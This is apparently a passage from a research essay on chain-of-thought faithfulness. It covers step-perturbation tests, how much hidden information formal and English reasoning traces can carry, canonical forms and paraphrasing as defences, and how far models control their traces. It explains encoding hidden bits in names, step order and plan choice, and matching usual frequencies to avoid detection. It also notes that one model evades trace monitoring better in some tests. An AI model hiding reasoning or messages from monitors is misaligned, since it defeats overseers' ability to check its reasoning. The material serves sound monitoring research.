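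If a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer, the answer depends on the program by construction. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver computes the answer from the chain. Because the solver produces the answer, the model cannot write a derivation and then ignore it.

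Pan and colleagues make the same argument for Logic-LM, but say that faithful reasoning is guaranteed only if the model formulates the problem correctly. This condition concerns whether the program translates the problem accurately, and the answer depends on the program even when it doesn't. If a model wrongly writes a limit of 28 kg for the van, the solver will answer "one trip" because of that limit, and a reader can trace the mistake to that line.

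Running the solver doesn't show why the model wrote this program and not another. Even the program `print(2)` completely determines its output. As described earlier, Amonkar and colleagues found that models often worked out the answer in English first and sometimes copied it into the program. In 84 cases, the English answer was wrong and the program did its own search, yet 37 of those programs gave the same wrong answer. The model may have misread the question and used the same misreading in both the English trace and the program.

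A simple way to detect copied answers is to run the program with different values. If the van's limit rises from 20 to 30 kg, a program that computes the answer should print 1, whereas `print(2)` will still print 2.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference an outside program makes. They used tasks in which a fixed rule turns a structured trace into an answer. In one, the model marks a chemistry solution against six to eight true-or-false criteria, each worth some points, and then gives the total. In another, it lists the values of a Python function's variables as the function runs and then gives the output. The researchers changed the model's criteria or values and asked for the answer again.

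Models often kept their original answer after their traces were edited. On the Python task, Qwen3-235B's output matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. The function was still in the prompt, so a good model could calculate the output from it and ignore the altered values. Telling models to prioritize the edited trace helped little and sometimes made things worse.

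In a second version, the models passed the trace to a tool that calculated the answer. The gap between agreement before and after the edits then nearly disappeared, falling below three percentage points for most combinations of model and task. This is good evidence for leaving the last stage to a program. However, it shows only that the models copied the edited trace into the tool call, which is much easier than reasoning from it.

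Another option is to make the trace the answer. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove statements from given facts and rules, and accepted a response only if the whole proof was correct. On one set of problems, Llama-3.2-3B went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5%. This setup rules out a correct answer after an invalid trace, which happened in the mazes. The proof still doesn't show why the model chose its steps, but someone who only wants a proof may not need to know that.

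### Does a well-typed trace certify faithfulness?

Perrier makes a stronger claim for typed steps. Using the Curry-Howard correspondence, Perrier argues that if a program can convert a trace into a well-typed proof, the trace has a "verifiable certificate" that it is faithful to the model's computation.

That correspondence relates a proof to a program, but the claim is about the process inside the model that produced the text. Suppose a prompt mentions that the three parcels weighed 28 kg in total. GPT-5 could copy that total and then write out the sums with the right units. The trace would pass, and its text would be the same if GPT-5 had added up the weights.

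Perrier's results don't show that the answer depends on the trace either. Programs that passed the strict gate were more often correct, but the experiment never changed a step to see whether the answer would change. The certificate establishes only validity under the type rules, so causal faithfulness needs a separate test.

### Changing a step in the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test of this kind for English traces. The researchers inserted a mistake into a trace, had the model continue from there, and recorded whether its answer changed. If the answer changed, the model was probably using the trace.

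In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used a similar test on more than 21,000 continuations by Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They started from correct solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The change led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's answers mostly did not depend on the trace when problems were easy for it, and depended on it more when problems were hard.

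The kind of change also mattered, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number misled the model 64.5% of the time, while changes of wording, such as a confident false statement, misled it less than a quarter of the time.

English also makes the results hard to classify. When the model got back to the right answer, it had either ignored the changed step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model decide which had happened. The share of continuations it classified as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions.

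A trace with a fixed format avoids this difficulty. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes while pairs of boxes swapped places. After each swap, the model wrote the contents of all the boxes. Suppose the letters start in the order A B C D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and swapping 2 and 3 then gives B C A D. If someone changes the first result to D A C B, the second swap should give D C A B. A program can calculate the expected result for any change, so no judge is necessary.

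The larger models' answers depended heavily on the written trace, and without one these models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the changed step 16–18% of the time for models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% for models with 14 billion. Some of this increase reflects skill, since a model must be able to track the boxes to follow a changed step. But when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the changed step, larger models still followed the changes more often.

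Earlier research had found the opposite on many tasks, with larger models depending less on their traces. The results are compatible if, as Korbak and colleagues expect, models depend on a trace mainly when they cannot solve the problem without one. Larger models would then need the trace for fewer problems but use it better when they do. The Python task fits this explanation too, because the best models could work from the function instead of the trace. A result for one task is therefore weak evidence about another, so anyone who depends on a trace should run the test on their own problems.

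### How to run the test

The test needs a trace that records intermediate results and a program that can calculate what should follow from them. Suppose a van takes parcels of 12, 7, 9, 11, 5 and 8 kg in that order and makes a delivery whenever the next parcel would bring it over 20 kg. The question is how much is in the van at the end. The tester changes the weight recorded after the third parcel from 9 to 4 kg:

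| Parcel loaded | Cargo in the original trace | Cargo after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 12 | 12 |
| 7 kg | 19 | 19 |
| 9 kg | 9 (new trip) | 4 (changed) |
| 11 kg | 20 | 15 |
| 5 kg | 5 (new trip) | 20 |
| 8 kg | 13 | 8 (new trip) |

A model that uses its trace should now answer 8 instead of 13. The full procedure, which mostly follows Xin, is this:

1. Choose problems that the model usually solves with a trace and rarely solves without one. Six parcels may be too few for a strong model.
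2. Keep the runs in which the trace is valid and the answer is correct.
3. Change one recorded result to another value that the grammar allows, and delete everything after it. Have a program calculate the new answer, and discard changes that would leave the answer the same.
4. Let the model continue, with the original question still in the prompt.
5. Count how often the model gives the predicted answer, the original answer, some other answer or unreadable text.
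6. Cut the same traces at the same points without changing them and let the model continue, to see how often it goes wrong anyway.

The next line of the trace often shows what happened. If the model writes 15 after the 11 kg parcel, it used the changed value. If it writes 20, it went back to the original 9 kg. A result that stands beside its own calculation, as in 12 + 9 = 20, is a poor choice to change because the model may detect the error and correct it. That would lower the score of a model that reads its trace closely.

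A high score shows that the model uses the recorded results, but something outside the trace could still influence the answer. To check for this, a tester can keep the trace fixed and change the prompt, for example by removing a remark that the job took two trips last week. If the answer changes, the trace left out something that influenced the answer.

Both tests require access to the whole trace. A tester who changed a Lean tactic in Aristotle's trace would leave the hidden English reasoning before it intact, so if the model recovered, it might have used that reasoning. Customers of the large AI companies usually can't see or edit the raw trace. They can still have the model write a program, run it themselves and change the input values, but this tests only the program, not the reasoning that led to it.

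## Measuring and reducing hidden information

Changing a recorded result can show whether a model uses what is written in its trace. But a trace could also hold hidden information in the choice between two wordings or the order of two steps. The model could use this information as private memory, or another program could read it as a message. For a formal trace, we can often count the versions that a checker would accept, and this count gives an upper limit on how much hidden information the trace can hold.

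### Counting the accepted traces

Suppose that N accepted traces all say the same thing. A writer and a reader who share a code can give each of them a different meaning, but N traces can't stand for more than N messages. There are 2ᵏ possible messages of k bits, so

$$2^k \le N, \quad\text{or}\quad k \le \log_2 N$$

This holds for any code, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

For the parcels, a compact way to write a plan is to list the trip that carries each parcel, in the order 12, 7 and 9 kg. Four plans with two trips are valid:

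| Plan | First trip | Second trip | Bits it could stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 12 and 7 kg | 9 kg | 00 |
| 122 | 12 kg | 7 and 9 kg | 01 |
| 211 | 7 and 9 kg | 12 kg | 10 |
| 221 | 9 kg | 12 and 7 kg | 11 |

All four plans show that two trips are enough, so the choice among them can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a program always takes the plan that comes first alphabetically, only 112 is left, and the choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

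The count depends on the language. A PDDL plan also gives the order in which the van loads the parcels, and either parcel in a pair can go first. That makes eight plans with two trips, or 3 bits. The validator VAL would also accept six plans with three trips, which brings the total to 14 plans, or about 3.8 bits. Those six are equivalent to the other eight if the question is only how to deliver the parcels, but they are wrong if it asks for the fewest trips.

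The order of steps can carry much more hidden information. Ten independent lemmas can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which is about 21.8 bits, and a hundred can carry about 525 bits. Dependencies between lemmas quickly reduce this capacity. If the ten lemmas form two separate chains of five, only 252 orders are possible (about 8 bits), and if each lemma needs the one before it, only one order is possible.

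Even a few hidden bits can matter. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and ten parcel plans together could carry a 20-bit message. But the limit describes only how much a code could carry, so a trace with room for many hidden bits may contain none.

### The free choices in four lines

Here is a short trace for the parcel problem:

```python
total = 12 + 7 + 9
one_trip = total <= 20
load = 12 + 7
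two_trips = load <= 20 and 9 <= 20
```

The second line is false and the fourth is true, so the minimum is two trips. Suppose the language has no comments and offers a separate list of 16 possible names for each of the four values. The writer can also choose the order of the lines, sums and conditions, and which parcels travel together, but the grammar fixes everything else.

| Free choice | Versions | Bits | Remedy |
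|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 65,536 | 16.0 | Rename the values x1, x2 and so on |
| Order of the numbers in the two sums | 12 | 3.6 | Sort the numbers |
| Order of the lines | 6 | 2.6 | Sort the lines |
| Order of the two conditions in the last line | 2 | 1.0 | Sort the conditions |
| Which parcels travel together | 2 | 1.0 | Choose the plan by a fixed rule |

The numbers of versions multiply, so the bits add, for a total of about 24 in this case. Two thirds of them come from the names, which don't affect the calculation.

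A program that applies all five remedies turns every version into the same text:

```python
x1 = 7 + 12
x2 = x1 <= 20 and 9 <= 20
x3 = 7 + 9 + 12
x4 = x3 <= 20
```

This is a canonical form, the single version that a fixed rule selects from all traces with the same meaning. The program has to apply the remedies in the right order. If it sorted the lines before removing the writer's names, those names would affect the order, and some hidden information would survive the renaming. Here the program replaced each name with the expression it stood for, then sorted the lines, then assigned the new names.

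### What each language leaves open

The same kinds of choice appear in all the languages discussed so far, but some are easier to remove than others.

| Language | Choices that do not affect the check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Names, comments, layout, order of independent lines, method of calculation | Rename, delete comments, reformat and sort, or run the program and keep only its output |
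| Z3 | Names, order of constraints, unnecessary constraints | Rename, sort, delete constraints that follow from the others |
| Lean | Names, comments, order of lemmas, unnecessary lemmas, choice of proof | Rename, delete, sort, or re-derive the proof and keep only the verdict |
| Typed steps | Free text, step labels, order, unnecessary steps | Delete the text and any step the answer does not use, then sort and renumber |
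| PDDL plans | Order of independent actions, unnecessary actions, choice of plan | Have a planner with fixed settings find the plan again |

Comments and other free text leave the most room for hidden information, because there is no fixed number of ways to write them. If a semi-formal language requires an English explanation for every step, those explanations therefore leave at least as much room as an ordinary English trace of the same length.

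Unnecessary steps can also carry hidden information. A model that chooses whether to include each of 16 true but irrelevant facts can encode 16 bits. If steps declare their dependencies, a program can delete the steps that the answer does not use. Aryal found needless intermediate claims in many of OpenAI's October proofs, which suggests that Lean proofs often contain steps that could be deleted. These claims may just be a habit of the model's, but a program can remove them whatever the reason for them.

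The choice of proof is harder to deal with. The parcel theorem is simple enough that a fixed procedure can prove it from the statement alone, so the model's proof can be thrown away. No such procedure could rediscover the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but the checker can run on the model's proof in isolation and pass on only the verdict. Lean's logic similarly treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

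The verdict can still carry one bit, because a model that can choose to submit a faulty proof can use "rejected" as a second message. Re-deriving the result with a fixed program removes this channel too, since the model then has no influence on the verdict.

Python is harder to put into canonical form than the other languages. No program can decide for every pair of Python programs whether they always give the same output, so a complete canonical form is impossible. Even sorting lines can be risky. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) point out in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that it can take a deep understanding of a large program to know whether two successive function calls can be swapped. They suggest coding standards that leave the writer fewer such choices. A trace language could go further and allow only functions without side effects, which return a value and change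 nothing else. Sorting the calls would then be safe as long as each call stayed after the ones that produce its inputs.

Some free choices are in the content itself. Roger and Greenblatt mention an encryption program that needs a large prime. Almost any prime of the right size would work, and a choice among all those with 1,024 binary digits could carry more than 1,000 bits. Renaming and sorting don't change the number. They propose penalizing primes that do not come from a common cryptographic library and, similarly, preferring the standard example of a concept to an unusual one.

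### Paraphrasing English

The usual defence for English traces is to have another model paraphrase the text, to change the wording while keeping the meaning. To measure how well this works, Roger and Greenblatt hid random messages in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the answers, and tried to recover the messages. GPT-4 wrote most of the original answers. The paraphraser has to be the weaker model, since a stronger one might detect the hidden message and preserve it.

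If a message of n bits comes through intact in a share f of cases, they estimate the capacity C, in bits per answer, as

$$C = n + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2\frac{1-f}{2^n-1}$$

For example, if 5% of 30-bit messages survived, the capacity would be about 1.2 bits per answer. The formula treats a message with one wrong bit as completely lost, so it underestimates the capacity somewhat, although two other estimation methods gave similar results.

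Several of the codes carried many bits per answer without paraphrasing. Paraphrasing reduced nearly all of them to below 2 bits per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt express as at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This reduction required a paraphraser that saw the question as well as the answer and kept only relevant content, and a penalty for answers that looked suspicious.

Paraphrasing did little harm to the maths answers. On the general instructions, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a reference answer 8% less often when they were paraphrased. Paraphrasing added about 5% to the price at the time and about 50% to the user's wait. Roger and Greenblatt expect a larger loss of quality for tasks such as poetry, where the exact wording matters.

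A program that puts a formal trace into canonical form has two advantages over a paraphraser. It follows fixed rules, so it can't understand a hidden message. The checker can also run again on the result to confirm that every step still passes. If a paraphraser changes 19 kg to 21 kg in an English trace, only a careful reader may notice.

### A measured rate and a counted maximum

The 3 bits per kilobyte for paraphrased English and the 2 bits for a parcel plan are different quantities and shouldn't be compared directly. The 3 bits were measured in 2023 using particular codes and a particular paraphraser, and a better code might carry more. Roger and Greenblatt think it possible that future models will find codes that people wouldn't think of, though they also note that their own codes used tools that a model would not have while writing. The 2 bits are a maximum that no code can exceed, but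 this kind of limit applies only to traces whose alternatives someone has counted correctly.

The units also differ, and bits per problem is the useful one for comparing languages. The plan 112 is three characters long, so 2 bits is about 667 bits per thousand characters. That is over 200 times the rate for paraphrased English, which makes the plan look very unsafe even though it can never carry more than 2 bits in total.

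A direct comparison would therefore have to use the same problems in both languages. Researchers could hide random messages in English and formal traces, paraphrase the English traces, put the formal ones into canonical form, and count how many bits per problem survived. They would also need to report how many of the altered traces still led to the right answer, since deleting the whole trace would remove every hidden bit. The 2023 measurements by Roger and Greenblatt can't replace the formal half of such a study because they covered only answers to instructions and maths questions. Roger and Greenblatt warn that code may be harder to paraphrase and may need reliable standardization, with unclear prospects of success.

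### Whether code is more predictable than English

The limit log₂ N gives every version the same weight, but a model does not write all versions equally often. Suppose it normally writes plan 112 in 85% of cases and each of the other three in 5%. The average uncertainty, or entropy, is then

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

A model that used all four plans equally often could still send 2 bits each time. But someone who compared many of its traces with its usual output would notice that 122, 211 and 221 had become five times as common. To avoid detection, the model has to use each plan at its usual frequency, which limits the hidden message to the entropy of those frequencies on average. Less information can therefore be hidden in more predictable text if the reader knows the usual frequencies.

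Code should be more predictable than prose because its grammar forces many tokens, such as the colon after a function's list of inputs. A program that names a value `limit` also has to keep using that name, whereas an English writer can switch between "the limit", "the maximum load" and "what the van can carry". This predictability would also leave less room for watermarks, which mark a model's output by slightly changing the probabilities of its tokens, since a watermark can't change those probabilities where only one token is possible.

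However, structured subject matter alone does not guarantee this. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers by Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Answers to the general instructions averaged 783 bits, and maths answers averaged 521. But the maths answers were shorter, and their entropy per character was slightly higher (0.65 bits against 0.61). These figures include differences in content as well as wording, so not all of this entropy is free choice in the sense used here.

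Length can also cancel out the advantage of code, because Lean proofs are often much longer than their English counterparts. If a Lean proof had a third as much freedom per character as an English proof but was ten times as long, it would leave more than three times as much room for hidden information in total.

Predictability is also an average over a whole text, so a writer can still hide a message in the few places where they have a choice. In the four-line trace, nearly every symbol outside the names is forced or almost forced, but the choice of names can carry 16 bits. Renaming the variables therefore protects a reader more than relying on the code being predictable.

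### How far models control their traces

A model could use free choices deliberately only if it has some control over how it writes its trace. OpenAI measures this control with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to each sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

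In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well 13 models could control their reasoning traces when instructed to. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also reduced control in one small open model, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly.

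These results were out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares traces of similar length, because long traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, but both show a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

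The trend seems likely to continue. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase this control, and expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. OpenAI saw reinforcement learning have the opposite effect in the small open model in March, so the effect probably depends on the model or on what the training rewards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

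A model that can control its trace may still be unable to hide reasoning in it. The evidence so far on hidden reasoning is mostly reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no sign that GPT-6 Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary text, and *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that models can become much less accurate when they reason in disguised text.

More control over its reasoning also makes a model better able to write a native formal trace. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase is unlikely to keep it in typed steps for a thousand tokens. GPT-6 Astra might manage both. But a model that can follow a demanding format can presumably also choose its names and the order of its steps on purpose, so canonical forms matter most for the models best suited to writing formal traces.

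### Whether the grammar or the canonical form protects

A strict grammar gives little protection against hidden information. Lean's grammar is much stricter than that of English, yet a Lean file can contain comments of any length and names of almost any kind. Constrained decoding enforces the grammar, but the model can still choose any output the grammar allows. The four-line trace had a far narrower grammar than Lean's, with no comments and only 16 possible names for each value. It still had room for 24 hidden bits, all of which the canonical form removed.

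A program can compute a canonical form only because the language has a fixed meaning. In arithmetic, it can establish that 12 + 7 and 7 + 12 are equal, but it has no comparable rule for deciding whether "the first two just fit" means the same as "there is barely room for both". A reader might think "just" and "barely" matter, perhaps because they suggest that the van is close to its limit. A paraphraser has to guess which differences matter, and it will sometimes keep one that carries a hidden message or remove one that the reader needed.

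The canonical form therefore provides the protection, and the formal language makes that form possible. Designers can also build the canonical form into the grammar. If the grammar has no comments, requires the names x1, x2 and so on in sequence, and accepts independent steps only in sorted order, it removes most free choices before the model writes anything. A mask can then enforce these rules during generation. Choices that depend on meaning, such as which parcels travel together, would still need a separate program.

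It also matters when the program applies the canonical form. Applying it after the model has finished protects readers, but the model could still have used its original wording as private memory while writing. For English, Roger and Greenblatt paraphrase a long trace at several points as the model writes it. The formal equivalent would be to replace each step with its canonical form before the model writes the next one. Neither method affects reasoning that never appears in the trace.

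This stricter arrangement may reduce accuracy. Codex, for example, did worse on school maths problems without descriptive variable names. Current models may depend less on such names, but anyone who renames values during generation should measure the loss. Renaming them afterwards doesn't reduce accuracy, but the model can still use the original names as private memory during generation.

### What canonical forms cost the reader

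Either way, the canonical version is harder for people to read. In the parcel trace, `two_trips` has become `x2`, and a reader has to look back to `x1` to learn what it means. The order of the lines is also unhelpful. A person would probably first explain why one trip is too few and then show a plan with two, but sorting reverses this because "7 + 12" comes before "7 + 9" alphabetically.

Tan's advice for making formal proofs readable conflicts with canonical forms. Writers who follow it use their freedom in presenting a proof to help the reader, and a program that removes this freedom also removes that help. If the program keeps only the verdict, the reader learns that a theorem is true but not why.

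Fixed software can restore some of what is lost. In PDDL, objects already have names such as `p12` from the problem file, and if a person wrote that file, the model did not choose them. A program can also turn each canonical step into a standard sentence, such as "The 7 and 12 kg parcels weigh 19 kg together, which is within the limit." Perrier's system already does something like this. The program generates the sentences from the canonical trace by fixed rules, so they add no free choices. They cannot explain why the model tried this pairing first, because the canonical form no longer contains that information.

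Another solution is to give other programs and models the canonical version and keep the original, with its names and comments, for people who want to understand the argument. This works as long as the original doesn't reach those programs or models. For example, a reader who pastes it into a chatbot to ask for an explanation passes on everything the canonical form was meant to remove.

How much hidden information a format should allow depends on who reads the trace and how much would do harm. A student learning from a proof has little reason to worry about the order of its lemmas, but a company whose agents pass thousands of traces to one another may want to leave them no free choices. Between these extremes, a designer can restore choices one at a time and calculate how much information each could hide. For example, a model that picks one of eight approved explanations for each step can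 hide at most 3 bits per step through that choice.
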